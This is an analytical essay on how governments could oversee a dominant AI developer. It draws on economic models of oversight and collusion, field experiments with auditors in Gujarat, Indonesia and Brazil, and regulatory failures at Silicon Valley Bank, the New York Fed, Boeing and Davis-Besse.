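Political scientists have long argued about whether legislators who delegate to experts in effect give up control. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes one camp that expects experts to mislead legislators systematically and another that trusts oversight to prevent it. An influential earlier paper, *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), distinguishes "police patrols", in which the overseer looks for problems itself, from "fire alarms", in which it waits for others to report them.

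Cameron and Gordon (2021) summarize the argument in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*. Administrative procedures give private interests ways to alert Congress when an agency is ignoring its wishes. Relying on these alarms is more efficient than constant patrols because other people do the monitoring, and agencies that expect an alarm may behave better. So a Congress that conducts few inspections has not necessarily abandoned oversight.

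The argument assumes that someone outside the leadership notices the problem and wants to report it, and that the overseer can tell a true alarm from a false one. Any of these assumptions can fail. Cameron and Gordon compare biased informants to students, who complain when a teaching assistant gives them an unexpectedly low grade but not when it is unexpectedly high. Users of an AI model may similarly complain when it refuses a harmless request, but a user who gets the dangerous help they wanted has no reason to complain.

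Informants can also raise too many alarms. In one line of research that Cameron and Gordon review, a dissenting judge on a lower court alerts the Supreme Court to a decision it would want to correct. If the dissenter's views are too extreme, the dissenter raises alarms so often that the higher court stops listening. An overseer would probably also stop listening to an engineer who objects to every training run, and might ignore the engineer's colleagues too if it cannot tell them apart.

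In their own model, which is about elections, Cameron and Gordon find that activists are rather unreliable informants, while a politician's challenger can be extremely informative if voters can verify the accusations with almost no effort. The nearest equivalent of a challenger in AI is a rival lab. Since a dominant developer has no real rival, most of the useful warnings about it would have to come from its own staff.

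Alarms can also come too late. Brookings (2016) describes fire-alarm oversight as a response to something going really wrong. That is tolerable when Congress can repair the damage, as with a badly run benefits programme. If the damage could be irreversible, the overseer needs patrols, or alarms from people who can see the problem before it causes harm.

### What the overseer loses when insiders go quiet

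A made-up example shows how much patrols and alarms can depend on each other. Suppose a developer makes 100 serious errors. Insiders notice 60, get 30 of those corrected and report the other 30 to the overseer, which acts on every report. The overseer also searches for the 40 errors insiders missed and finds 30% of them, or 12. Together they catch 30 + 30 + 12 = 72 errors.

In this example, 70 of 100 errors get past the internal checks, and the overseer catches 42 of those, or 60%. That rate depends on insiders, who reported 30 of the 42. If the developer silences them completely, the overseer has only its own searches and catches 30 of the 100 errors.

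| Illustrative arrangement | Corrected inside | Caught by the overseer | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders can correct errors and report them | 30 | 42 | 72 |
| Insiders can correct errors but not report them | 30 | 21 | 51 |
| Insiders can do neither | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The middle row is probably closest to what advocates of unified command have in mind, since few leaders would forbid their engineers to fix mistakes. If the overseer still finds 30% of whatever remains, the total is 21 lower than in the first row, even though the only change inside the company is that employees no longer talk to the overseer.

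The bottom row may be too pessimistic, because errors that insiders would have noticed could be easier to find than the others. If an overseer caught half of those 60 errors by itself, plus 12 of the remaining 40, it would find 42 in all, still well short of the 72 in the first row. To match that row without any insiders, it would need to find 72% of all errors, more than twice its original rate.

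The first row may also be too optimistic, because no real overseer acts on every report. If it acted on only half, the total would fall to 57. Insiders' reports help less when the overseer is overloaded or has learned to ignore alarms. The percentages are invented, so the example cannot show how large the loss would be at a real company. But it does show that an overseer's record while insiders are free to speak is a poor guide to how it would perform without them.

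### Paying an inspector not to look

In the models so far, the overseer acts honestly on whatever it finds. In an influential 1986 model by the economist Jean Tirole, a principal relies on a supervisor to watch an agent, and the agent can pay the supervisor to hide the findings. In AI, the principal might be a legislature, the supervisor an inspector and the agent a developer.

The government can respond by rewarding the inspector for reporting bad news. Suppose the developer would lose S if the inspector reported the truth. Secret payments are costly to disguise, so the inspector gains only a fraction k of whatever the developer spends on them. An inspector who considers only money will report honestly if the reward R is at least kS. If S is 10 billion dollars and k is only 1%, R would have to be 100 million dollars, and it is hard to imagine a government paying an inspector that much.

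The calculation leaves out conscience and the fear of prison, which both make bribery harder. But the payment could be a well-paid job at the developer a year later, which is often legal. The model also assumes that the inspector can hide evidence but not invent it. If inspectors could invent it, large rewards for reporting bad news would encourage false accusations.

Collusion can also begin before a supervisor has found anything to hide. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend Tirole's model to a supervisor who accepts a payment to stop monitoring. They show that the principal can ignore this kind of collusion when monitoring is likely to produce information cheaply. Evaluating a frontier AI model is not cheap, so AI oversight probably has to account for it. An inspector paid not to look files no false report and may simply appear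 overworked.

Some overseers favor the people they regulate without being paid to, because they come to think like them. *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) considers a regulator who may identify with the industry, and public hearings where watchdog groups can try to change a proposed rule. Watchdog groups can thus correct a regulator as well as a firm, but only if they know enough to object.

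Another remedy is to divide the regulator's job. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, show that splitting tasks and monitoring tools among several regulators can reduce the harm they do by colluding with the firm, even if none of them is public-spirited. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, explain that each regulator sees different information and does not know what the others have seen, which makes it harder for any of them to strike an efficient secret deal with the firm. For an AI developer, one body might inspect training data and another security, without sharing files. But some dangers may be visible only to someone who sees both sets of files.

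Hiriart and colleagues study a different division, between a monitor who inspects before an accident and one who investigates afterwards. They assume that large bribes are disproportionately costly to hide. If hiding a bribe of b million dollars costs b² thousand dollars, for example, one bribe of 10 million costs 100,000 dollars to hide, while two bribes of 5 million cost 50,000 in total. A single monitor who deals with the firm both before and after an accident can spread out the payments. This is harder with two monitors, and the first has to worry that the second will uncover the deal. In this model the two checks reinforce each other, so a government gets more value from its inspectors when its accident investigators are tough.

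Their examples include Canada, where the Department of Transport once set aviation safety standards, enforced them and investigated crashes, until the government created a separate investigation board. In AI, a separate investigator would be most useful after small accidents and near misses, before anything irreversible happens.

Splitting the job also has drawbacks. Hiriart and colleagues cite work by Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny in which several corrupt officials each demand their own bribe and take more in total than one official would.

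### Penalties large enough to matter

Even a well-informed, honest overseer needs the developer to care about its findings. In the standard economic account of deterrence, someone who can gain G by breaking a rule faces a penalty F with probability p. The expected penalty is pF, so the rule deters a purely self-interested actor only if pF is greater than G. If cheating is worth $10 billion and the overseer catches it 30% of the time, the penalty must exceed $10 billion/0.3, or about $33 billion.

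Better information reduces the penalty needed to deter violations. If reports from insiders raised the chance of detection to 60%, a penalty of about 17 billion would be enough. A developer that silences its critics therefore makes any given fine a weaker deterrent, as well as hiding particular violations.

The formula assumes that the developer knows the odds, cares only about the expected amount of money and can pay the penalty. The last assumption is a serious problem in risky industries. Hiriart and colleagues note that limited liability generally protects firms whose accidents could cost more than they own, and that no insurer would fully cover the largest accidents. If a court could seize only 20 billion dollars from a developer, F cannot exceed 20 billion, and the overseer must catch more than half of all violations to deter one that would gain the developer 10 billion. Some AI laws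 also cap penalties, which raises the required chance of detection further.

A government can get around part of this by taking away future benefits instead of imposing fines. In Hiriart and colleagues' model, the firm gets a reward t if it avoids an accident, which could represent a licence renewal or customers' goodwill. Taking care costs the firm ψ and raises the chance of avoiding an accident from π₀ to π₁. Without inspections, the firm takes care only if t is at least ψ/(π₁ − π₀). If care costs $1 billion and raises the chance from 90% to 95%, the reward must be at least $20 billion, because the firm would probably avoid an accident even if it were careless. If inspectors have a 30% chance of discovering carelessness and cancelling the reward, about $3.1 billion is enough.

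So a fairly modest chance of detection can provide much of the deterrence of an enormous penalty. But the threat to cancel the reward has to be believable. A government can withdraw a contract from one of five competing developers without much disruption, but withdrawing it from the only capable developer would also hurt the government. The formula is least reassuring when G is power instead of money, because a leader who expects to control the courts after breaking the rule can treat F as zero.

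### Waiting for approval or carrying on until stopped

Oversight takes time, and AI research may speed up while an overseer deliberates. If a review takes T weeks and research runs at s times its old pace, then research advances during the review by as much as it used to in sT weeks. At four times the old pace, an eight-week review spans what used to be 32 weeks of progress, and the overseer would have to finish in two weeks to fall no further behind than before. Anthropic has measured the pace of its own research, but s is still hard to estimate because faster coding does not speed up every part of a project equally.

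Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that time pressure also makes an overseer less careful. In one version, the boss investigates after receiving a proposal, and the project earns nothing until she approves it. The sooner the product will become obsolete, the less she gains from finding a better alternative, so she investigates for less time.

A simplified calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the overseer has a steady 10% chance per week of learning what it needs to know, and an unexamined plan is worth half as much to it as its preferred one. If interest rates are zero, the overseer does best to stop investigating when only ten weeks of the product's life remain. It will investigate for up to 20 weeks if the product lasts 30, and for at most two if the product lasts 12. If the product lasts ten weeks or less, it will approve without looking. The result depends on whether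 the overseer's methods speed up along with the developer's. An overseer that learns three times as fast can investigate a ten-week product for nearly seven weeks.

The model assumes that the overseer wants the product. An overseer with no stake in the developer's success could take longer to check, because the lost earnings would not matter to it. A defence ministry waiting for a new weapon would have a strong reason to hurry. An overseer's loyalties therefore partly determine how carefully it checks.

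A slow review harms different people depending on whether work can continue during it. If the developer needs approval first, much of the harm from delay falls on the developer and on customers who would have benefited from the system. The developer therefore has a reason to hand over evidence quickly, and also to lobby for shorter reviews. If work continues until the overseer stops it, the public carries the risk from the sT weeks of progress made during the review. The developer then has a reason to answer questions slowly, and an overseer that never finishes its review has in practice approved the project.

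Aghion and Tirole call the second arrangement "ex post validation". The subordinate can start a project without permission, and the boss can stop it later at a cost c. She stops it only if the loss from letting it continue exceeds c, so she tolerates problems she would have prevented at the approval stage. A developer can make this worse by signing up customers quickly, since every customer who depends on the system adds to the cost of stopping it.

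A rough comparison can help to choose between prior approval and later review. Suppose that a review takes T weeks, that waiting costs society d per week for each project, that a fraction q of projects are dangerous, and that a dangerous one does h of harm per week until someone stops it. Prior approval costs dT per project and later review costs qhT on average, so prior approval is better when qh is greater than d. If waiting costs 100 million dollars a week and one project in 50 is dangerous, prior approval is better when a dangerous project would do more than 5 billion dollars of harm per week.

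The length of the review drops out of the comparison because it affects both costs equally. The comparison assumes that the two kinds of review are equally good at finding danger and that stopping a project ends the harm. If some harm is permanent, such as the theft of a model's weights, the case for prior approval is stronger than the formula implies. The case is weaker if an overloaded overseer approves everything to avoid complaints about delay. The developer may also object to prior approval even when society would benefit from it, because the developer bears much of d but only a small part of h.

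An overseer can use both rules by requiring approval only for steps that would be hard to undo, such as releasing a model's weights or letting a model act without supervision. It could let routine experiments continue and review them later. The developer would have an incentive to describe a risky step as routine, so the overseer would need inspectors or employees who could tell the difference.

The usual objection to prior approval is that competitors who do not have to wait will gain on the developer, by sT weeks of progress if they work at the same pace. This is a serious objection for a lab with rivals a few months behind. A dominant developer can wait much longer without losing its lead, so the objection is weakest for the kind of developer that most needs a check.

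## Field experiments with inspectors and auditors

Economic models show how an inspector's pay and loyalties could ruin oversight, but not how often this happens or how much a reform would help. Several governments have assigned audits or inspections at random, which let researchers compare sites that got them with similar sites that did not. These studies covered factories, village roads, town budgets and workplaces, and none involved AI.

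### Auditors paid by the plants they audit

In 1996 the high court of the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that tested an alternative to having plants choose and pay their own auditors. The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories.

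Under the old system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor, and the regulator did little to check the results, although the formal rules were strict. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (around $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

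To check the auditors' reports, the researchers sent independent engineers to repeat the measurements at some of the plants still under the old system. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Auditors had reported 73% of plants as just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, while the engineers found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings were reported as within the limit when the true level was above it.

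For 233 of the plants, the researchers changed the auditors' incentives. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers', ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

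Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a false pass. They still placed 39% of soot and dust readings just under the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings, so some cheating continued. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants audited under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, mainly because of cleaner wastewater. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) The size of this effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

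The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity over 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when it was less than one and a half times the limit. As the deterrence formula implies, better detection did little where the likely penalty was small.

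The reform did not lead more plants to submit audits. In both groups, roughly three in ten plants submitted nothing in a given year, usually claiming that the rules did not apply to them. Duflo and colleagues suspect that the dirtiest plants under the old system were especially likely not to submit. Milgrom's unravelling, in which parties disclose because silence is taken as bad news, fails when they have an innocent excuse for silence.

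### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, pooled pay and repeat measurements, because every plant in the reformed group got all three. The sample was too small to test each alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that the three parts probably depended on each other. Without repeat measurements, auditors could pocket the extra money from higher fees or return some of it to the plant. With repeat measurements but no random assignment, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency so that plants would hire them again. Random assignment would help little if the fee did not cover the cost of the work.

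The evidence on the bonus for accuracy, which began a year after the other reforms, is weaker. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no such jump at the other plants. The bonus probably made auditors more honest, although anything else that changed for the reformed plants at the start of that year could also have caused the jump. Tentative evidence suggests that repeat measurements also helped on their own. Late in the experiment, when engineers began to visit plants under the old system, auditors whose readings they had recently checked became more accurate at those plants.

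The researchers could rule out the explanation that the reform simply attracted more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants they were assigned to than at plants that had hired them. Some AI developers also choose and pay their own outside evaluators. Those evaluators may be conscientious, but many of the auditors in Gujarat may have been too, so it is risky to rely on an evaluator's reputation.

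The reform seems to have been worth its cost, with tentative estimates of $1,300 in costs and $7,300 in benefits per plant. According to 3ie, a nonprofit that helped fund the trial, the regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking of auditors in January 2015. It is less certain that the benefits will last, because auditors and the engineers who check them may take more than two years to start colluding. The trial reduced the risk of collusion by using engineers from colleges that never audited these plants.

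### More visits to the same plants

The Gujarat regulator also tried sending its own inspectors to some plants twice as often, with the extra visits assigned at random. Compliance rose only slightly (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*).

The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose. When it made its own choices, the regulator visited half of the plants less than once a year, but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues fitted a model to the results and estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The regulator therefore had some idea which plants to inspect, but its information was still poor, and the researchers estimated that better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

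Random assignment helped a lot with auditors, because it breaks the tie between an auditor and a client, but it helped little with inspections, because it ignores what inspectors already know. An AI regulator could assign evaluators at random and let experienced inspectors decide which training runs to examine.

Random inspections can make workplaces safer. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that safety inspectors had visited at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Relative to the comparison group, injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% and injury costs by 26%, with no sign of lost jobs or sales.

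The Californian and Indian results may be compatible. A workplace may be able to fix an unguarded machine permanently, while a factory has to keep paying to treat its wastewater. The first inspection may also matter more than the next few, and in Gujarat, nearly four in five of the plants that submitted audits had already had an inspection in the year before the experiment.

### Auditors and neighbours

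Professional inspectors are expensive, and an alternative is to rely on the people a project affects. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, compared the two approaches in 608 Indonesian villages. Each was about to surface a dirt road under a national programme that typically gave a village about $8,800. Once the roads were built, engineers dug samples out of them to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel they contained. Olken's team also surveyed prices and wages, and compared its estimate of the real cost with what each village said it had spent. The team built four short test roads to measure how much material normally disappears without theft.

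A project usually had a 4% chance of a government audit. In randomly chosen areas, villages learned before construction that an audit was certain. Missing spending averaged 19.2% in these villages and 27.7% in the others. The estimated effect is about eight percentage points in most versions of the analysis. One version for the roads alone gives 4.8 points, which could be due to chance.

The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the audit itself. The engineers measured the roads before the final audits, and villages already audited during construction did no better than those still waiting for an audit.

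Even so, nearly a fifth of the money was missing in villages that knew auditors would come. The auditors found at least one fault in 90% of villages, but mostly bad paperwork, such as missing receipts or unrecorded bids. They had enough evidence to prosecute in few cases, if any. They read out their findings at a public meeting, and audits had the largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years. There, Olken's estimates suggest that missing spending would fall to about 6%. Safety inspectors at an AI developer could also end up finding mostly paperwork faults, since an incomplete test log is easier to prove than a decision to hide a dangerous result.

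Officials may also have shifted their misconduct to areas the auditors did not check, such as hiring for the road. In audited villages, the project head's relatives became 14 percentage points more likely to work on the road for pay, a large increase given that only 30% of surveyed households had someone working on it. Olken thinks nepotism is the more likely explanation, but acknowledges that officials who feared an audit may have wanted workers they could trust. An AI developer that expects close scrutiny of its cybersecurity could similarly take more risks in areas that get less scrutiny.

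Olken also tried to get more villagers involved. In some villages, the researchers handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending. In others, they added anonymous comment forms. The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, and villages returned an average of 140 completed forms per meeting. Yet neither approach had a clear effect on total missing spending.

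Invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but did not reduce missing materials, which made up much more of the budget. Workers who came to a meeting could demand their own pay, while thinner gravel harmed each villager only slightly. Villagers seem, if anything, to have known more about the missing materials than about the missing wages, so ignorance was probably not the main problem. Users of an AI system may similarly complain about errors that cost them money and leave others to worry about a small risk to everyone.

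The comment forms reduced missing spending when schoolchildren took them home. When neighbourhood heads linked to the village government handed them out, the forms had no detectable effect, and the comments were more favourable even though more money was missing. Presumably the heads gave the forms to their supporters. An overseer that wants to hear from a developer's employees should therefore choose whom to interview itself, or let anyone contact it directly.

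### What follows an audit

Brazil's government chooses municipalities by lottery and audits their use of federal funds. According to *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?* (Varella, 2020), the main study of this programme covered 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, so nearly 300 of the audits were repeats. Because of the lottery, researchers could study what happens after auditors leave by comparing towns that had been audited before with towns that had not.

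*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made later legal action 20% more likely. The reduction in corruption is modest, but it came after the audit was over. It is not directly comparable to Olken's figure from Indonesia, where officials were still waiting for their final audit when he measured the roads.

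Different penalties also seem to have deterred officials in the two countries. Indonesian audits worked best before an election, whereas Avis and colleagues estimate that most of the Brazilian effect came from fear of penalties other than losing votes. The Brazilian result is more encouraging for oversight of a private developer, whose chief executive does not face voters, but it depends on officials believing that an audit could lead to serious consequences.

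These experiments make a good case that companies should not choose or pay their own auditors, and that bad reports should have consequences. They give much less support for simply inspecting more often. Doubling inspections in Gujarat brought only a small improvement, although more honest auditors led similar plants to clean up.

### What changes with a single developer

None of these experiments tested whether outside oversight can replace internal checks. Each changed the outside scrutiny but not whatever internal critics the organization had. The results show that governments can improve outside oversight, but they don't show how well it would work without internal critics.

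Assigning auditors at random would also be less effective with only one developer to oversee. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked with the plants in the first year. If only three or four firms had the skills to evaluate a frontier model, the developer could get to know all of them, even if the government chose among them at random.

Gujarat's repeat measurements relied on a known standard, a limit of 150 milligrams of soot and dust per cubic metre. A second engineer with the same equipment could check a reading a few days later. There is no comparable limit for a model's tendency to deceive people. Two competent evaluators might honestly disagree about it, and a bonus for agreement could encourage them to copy each other's methods. Repeat checks would work better for simpler facts, such as whether the developer ran a test on the model it named, or how much computing power it used.

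The researchers could also measure harm directly, by sampling wastewater or digging up a road. With AI, the worst harms may be rare and sudden, so a few years without one would be weak evidence that oversight was working. Factories such as dye works also changed little while researchers studied them. More than five years passed between the start of the Gujarat audit trial and the regulator's decision to adopt its main reforms. An evaluation method for frontier AI could become obsolete well before a trial that long ended.

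These problems apply to the oversight of any frontier developer, and better tests could reduce some of them. For a dominant developer, the most important limitation is that the state in all these studies was far stronger than the people it inspected. Gujarat's regulator was responsible for about 20,000 plants and could do without any one of them. In the year before the trial, it had cut off electricity or another utility at about 10% of the plants that later submitted audits. A government could not so easily punish a developer it depended on. Honest evaluators might then have little effect, just as honest auditors did not noticeably reduce emissions from plants only slightly over the pollution limit.

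## The record of inspectors and courts in banking, aviation, nuclear power and surveillance

The auditors in Gujarat and Indonesia made short visits to fairly small organizations. Bank supervisors, aircraft regulators, nuclear inspectors and surveillance judges deal with large hierarchies for years, so they more closely resemble what an overseer of a dominant AI developer would be. When these overseers have failed, official investigators have often worked out what the overseers knew, when they knew it and what they did next.

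### Silicon Valley Bank

The Federal Reserve assigns a team of supervisors to each large bank it oversees. The team meets managers regularly, reads internal risk reports and can tell the bank to fix problems by issuing "matters requiring attention". Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, grew so fast that it got such a team in 2021. It had put much of its customers' money into bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits exceeded the federal insurance limit, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On March 9, 2023, they withdrew about $42 billion, and the bank failed the next morning.

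The supervisors had seen much of this coming. According to the Federal Reserve's review of its own conduct, published that April, the new team began examining the bank's liquidity (its ability to pay depositors who want their money back) in August 2021. By November it had sent the bank six findings, including one that the bank's main stress test relied on inappropriate assumptions. The team considered downgrading the bank's governance rating that autumn but decided to do another examination first, partly because a previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier.

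On May 31, 2022, the Federal Reserve (2022) told Silicon Valley Bank in a letter to fix its board oversight, risk management and internal audit by the end of August. Supervisors downgraded the bank's supervisory rating on August 17, nine months after they had first considered doing so. They then began drafting a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement agreement, and were still drafting it when the bank failed almost seven months later.

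The bank's own stress test for August 2022 projected that it would be about $18 billion short after 30 days of heavy withdrawals. In October, managers changed the test's assumptions, which cut the projected 30-day need by about $13 billion without adding any cash. Supervisors knew about the change and planned to examine it in 2023. They had continued to call the bank's liquidity sufficient, although the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, another part of the review, concludes that an order to raise more liquidity immediately would have been appropriate.

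The supervisors had most of the raw facts, but they did not understand how much danger the bank was in, and they were slow to act on the problems they did understand. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. In 2021, supervisors told the bank to expect an enforcement agreement about its computer systems, then dropped the idea because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. Between 2016 and 2022, the banking industry's assets grew by 37% while the Fed's supervisory staff shrank by 3%. The Fed's inspector general also concluded that supervision had not kept up with the bank's growth (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023).

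The supervisors may also have spread their attention too widely. According to testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), they did not prioritize their findings or aim them at the risks that made the bank fail. The Fed's list of the 31 findings still open when it failed partly supports this. Judging by their titles, 13 concerned computer systems or data, while seven concerned liquidity or interest rates. Still, those seven included the most important problems, and the supervisors could have pressed harder on them without dropping the rest.

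The Fed also reviewed its own supervisors. Staff at its Washington headquarters rated the San Francisco branch's oversight of large banks "Strong" for 2022 and praised the team's "superior ability". These staff had also taken part in decisions about the bank, so they were partly evaluating their own work. Guards who watch each other, as Hurwicz described, need to be more separate than this.

Silicon Valley Bank comes closest of these cases to testing outside oversight without working internal checks. Its auditors did not challenge managers enough, and the bank had no chief risk officer from April to December 2022. The review found that managers mostly fixed problems only after supervisors had pointed them out. Supervisors therefore had to supply nearly all of the criticism, and they did so too slowly. This is only one bank, and its managers may have been unusually bad, but the case is some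 evidence against relying on outsiders to criticize an AI developer.

### Deference at the New York Fed

After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed, which supervises many of Wall Street's largest banks, asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) quotes his 2009 report, which described a culture too risk-averse to respond quickly. Some employees thought supervisors had shown "excessive deference to banks" and been less forceful as a result. One supervisor told him: "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim says that senior officers asked him to delete the remark, giving no reason, and that he refused.

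One anonymous remark cannot show how common capture was, but the New York Fed itself commissioned the investigation behind the report. Nobody involved needed to take a bribe, because supervisors who spend every day at a bank can come to identify with it, like the regulators in Laffont and Tirole's model.

The problem resurfaced in 2014, when Carmen Segarra, a former New York Fed examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, released secret recordings of meetings with her colleagues and superiors. She said the Fed had fired her for refusing to soften a finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy. The Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. In *Senate Hearing 113-570* that year, a senator cited former employees' reports about examination teams and worried that the New York Fed had returned to business as usual. Whatever the reason for Segarra's dismissal, Congress and the public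 learned of these disputes from people who had worked at the New York Fed. An overseer can silence its own critics too, so an AI regulator would need internal pluralism even if the developer had none.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

Certifying a new airliner takes more engineers than the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has, so the agency delegates much of the work to employees of the manufacturer. Boeing pays the "authorized representatives" who work there, but they are supposed to check its designs on the FAA's behalf. They can attend design meetings and read internal test results, so they have better access than almost any outside inspector.

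The Boeing 737 MAX showed how little this access can achieve. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing had not told pilots that the software existed.

Authorized representatives knew about several parts of the danger, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test, and investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2013 a representative agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing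 system, because Boeing feared calling it new would lead to more certification work and pilot training.

Some representatives did object inside the company. In 2015, one asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS. In 2016, one raised concerns about false sensor data and about whether pilots could cope if the software activated repeatedly, as happened in both crashes. Boeing did not deal with the concerns properly, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA.

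A Boeing survey from the same year suggests why. Of the representatives who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The House Transportation Committee also acknowledges that, in some of these cases, representatives broke no FAA regulation or guidance by staying silent. The representatives had access and a duty to the public, but the company they were checking controlled their careers.

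In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Within hours, FAA officials agreed to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. They did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash. FAA managers also sided with Boeing over their own technical experts on lightning protection for the 787. When the agency surveyed its safety staff, 49% of respondents doubted that it would address safety concerns.

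After the first crash, the FAA knew that MCAS could be deadly. An internal analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, about 15 more fatal crashes could occur over the fleet's lifetime. Over several decades, that would average one every few years, so officials may have thought they had time. The agency had already warned pilots, and it let the planes fly while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first. The FAA grounded the plane three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

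Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which is a reason for caution about its conclusion that Boeing had captured the FAA. Their authorship matters less for the test results, emails and survey, which came from Boeing.

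### What changed at Boeing afterwards

The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months. In September 2020 the House Transportation Committee (2020) announced a bipartisan bill to strengthen certification, and Congress passed a reform law that December. The law gave the FAA more say over which of the manufacturers' employees could act on its behalf, and prohibited interference with those employees. It also required manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS and extended whistleblower protection to their employees.

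These changes addressed the right problems, but they did not fix Boeing quickly. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because the bolts meant to hold it were missing. A month later, an expert committee that the 2020 law had created reported that some Boeing employees still doubted they could raise concerns without retaliation. The FAA's head, Michael Whitaker, told senators that the agency had been "too hands-off" and had relied too much on auditing paperwork.

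The FAA responded to the blowout by capping 737 MAX production at 38 a month and sending more inspectors to the factory. It did not raise the cap until October 2025. A production limit is easy to check and hurts the company every month, which gives managers a reason to fix problems promptly. Governments could similarly limit how much computing power a developer uses until it has fixed a safety problem. But such a limit would do much more harm to a government that relied on one AI developer for defence than the 737 MAX cap did to airlines, which could keep flying older planes or buy from Airbus.

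### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants to watch operations and read the operator's reports. The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had two resident inspectors while acid was corroding a hole in the top of its reactor.

At Davis-Besse, tubes passing through the reactor's steel lid cracked and leaked cooling water containing boric acid, which corroded the lid for at least four years. In March 2002, workers found a pineapple-sized cavity that had gone through about six inches of steel. Only a lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the cooling water. If it had burst and the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted.

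The inspectors had seen many of the symptoms, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. Unexplained leakage had risen from about 0.06 gallons a minute to between 0.15 and 0.25, even after the plant repaired a faulty valve. Workers cleaned acid from the air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, though the coolers had seldom needed cleaning before. Acid clogged the radiation monitors hundreds of times, and their filters collected rust. A plant official said that in 2000 he had shown one inspector photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid. The inspector did not remember the photographs but said he would not have thought them important.

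The NRC's limit on leaks helped to hide the danger at Davis-Besse. It allowed up to one gallon of unidentified leakage a minute, and the leak that caused most of the damage was probably about 0.025 gallons a minute. The inspectors also assumed that the plant would clean the reactor's lid before restarting, and the plant's records wrongly showed that it had. The plant produced several hundred problem reports a month, too many for two people to follow up.

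The NRC considered the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, a "good performer" and therefore inspected it less. Letting regulators choose where to inspect helped in Gujarat, but it worked badly here because the NRC misjudged which plants were risky. An AI company with a reputation for taking safety seriously could escape scrutiny in the same way.

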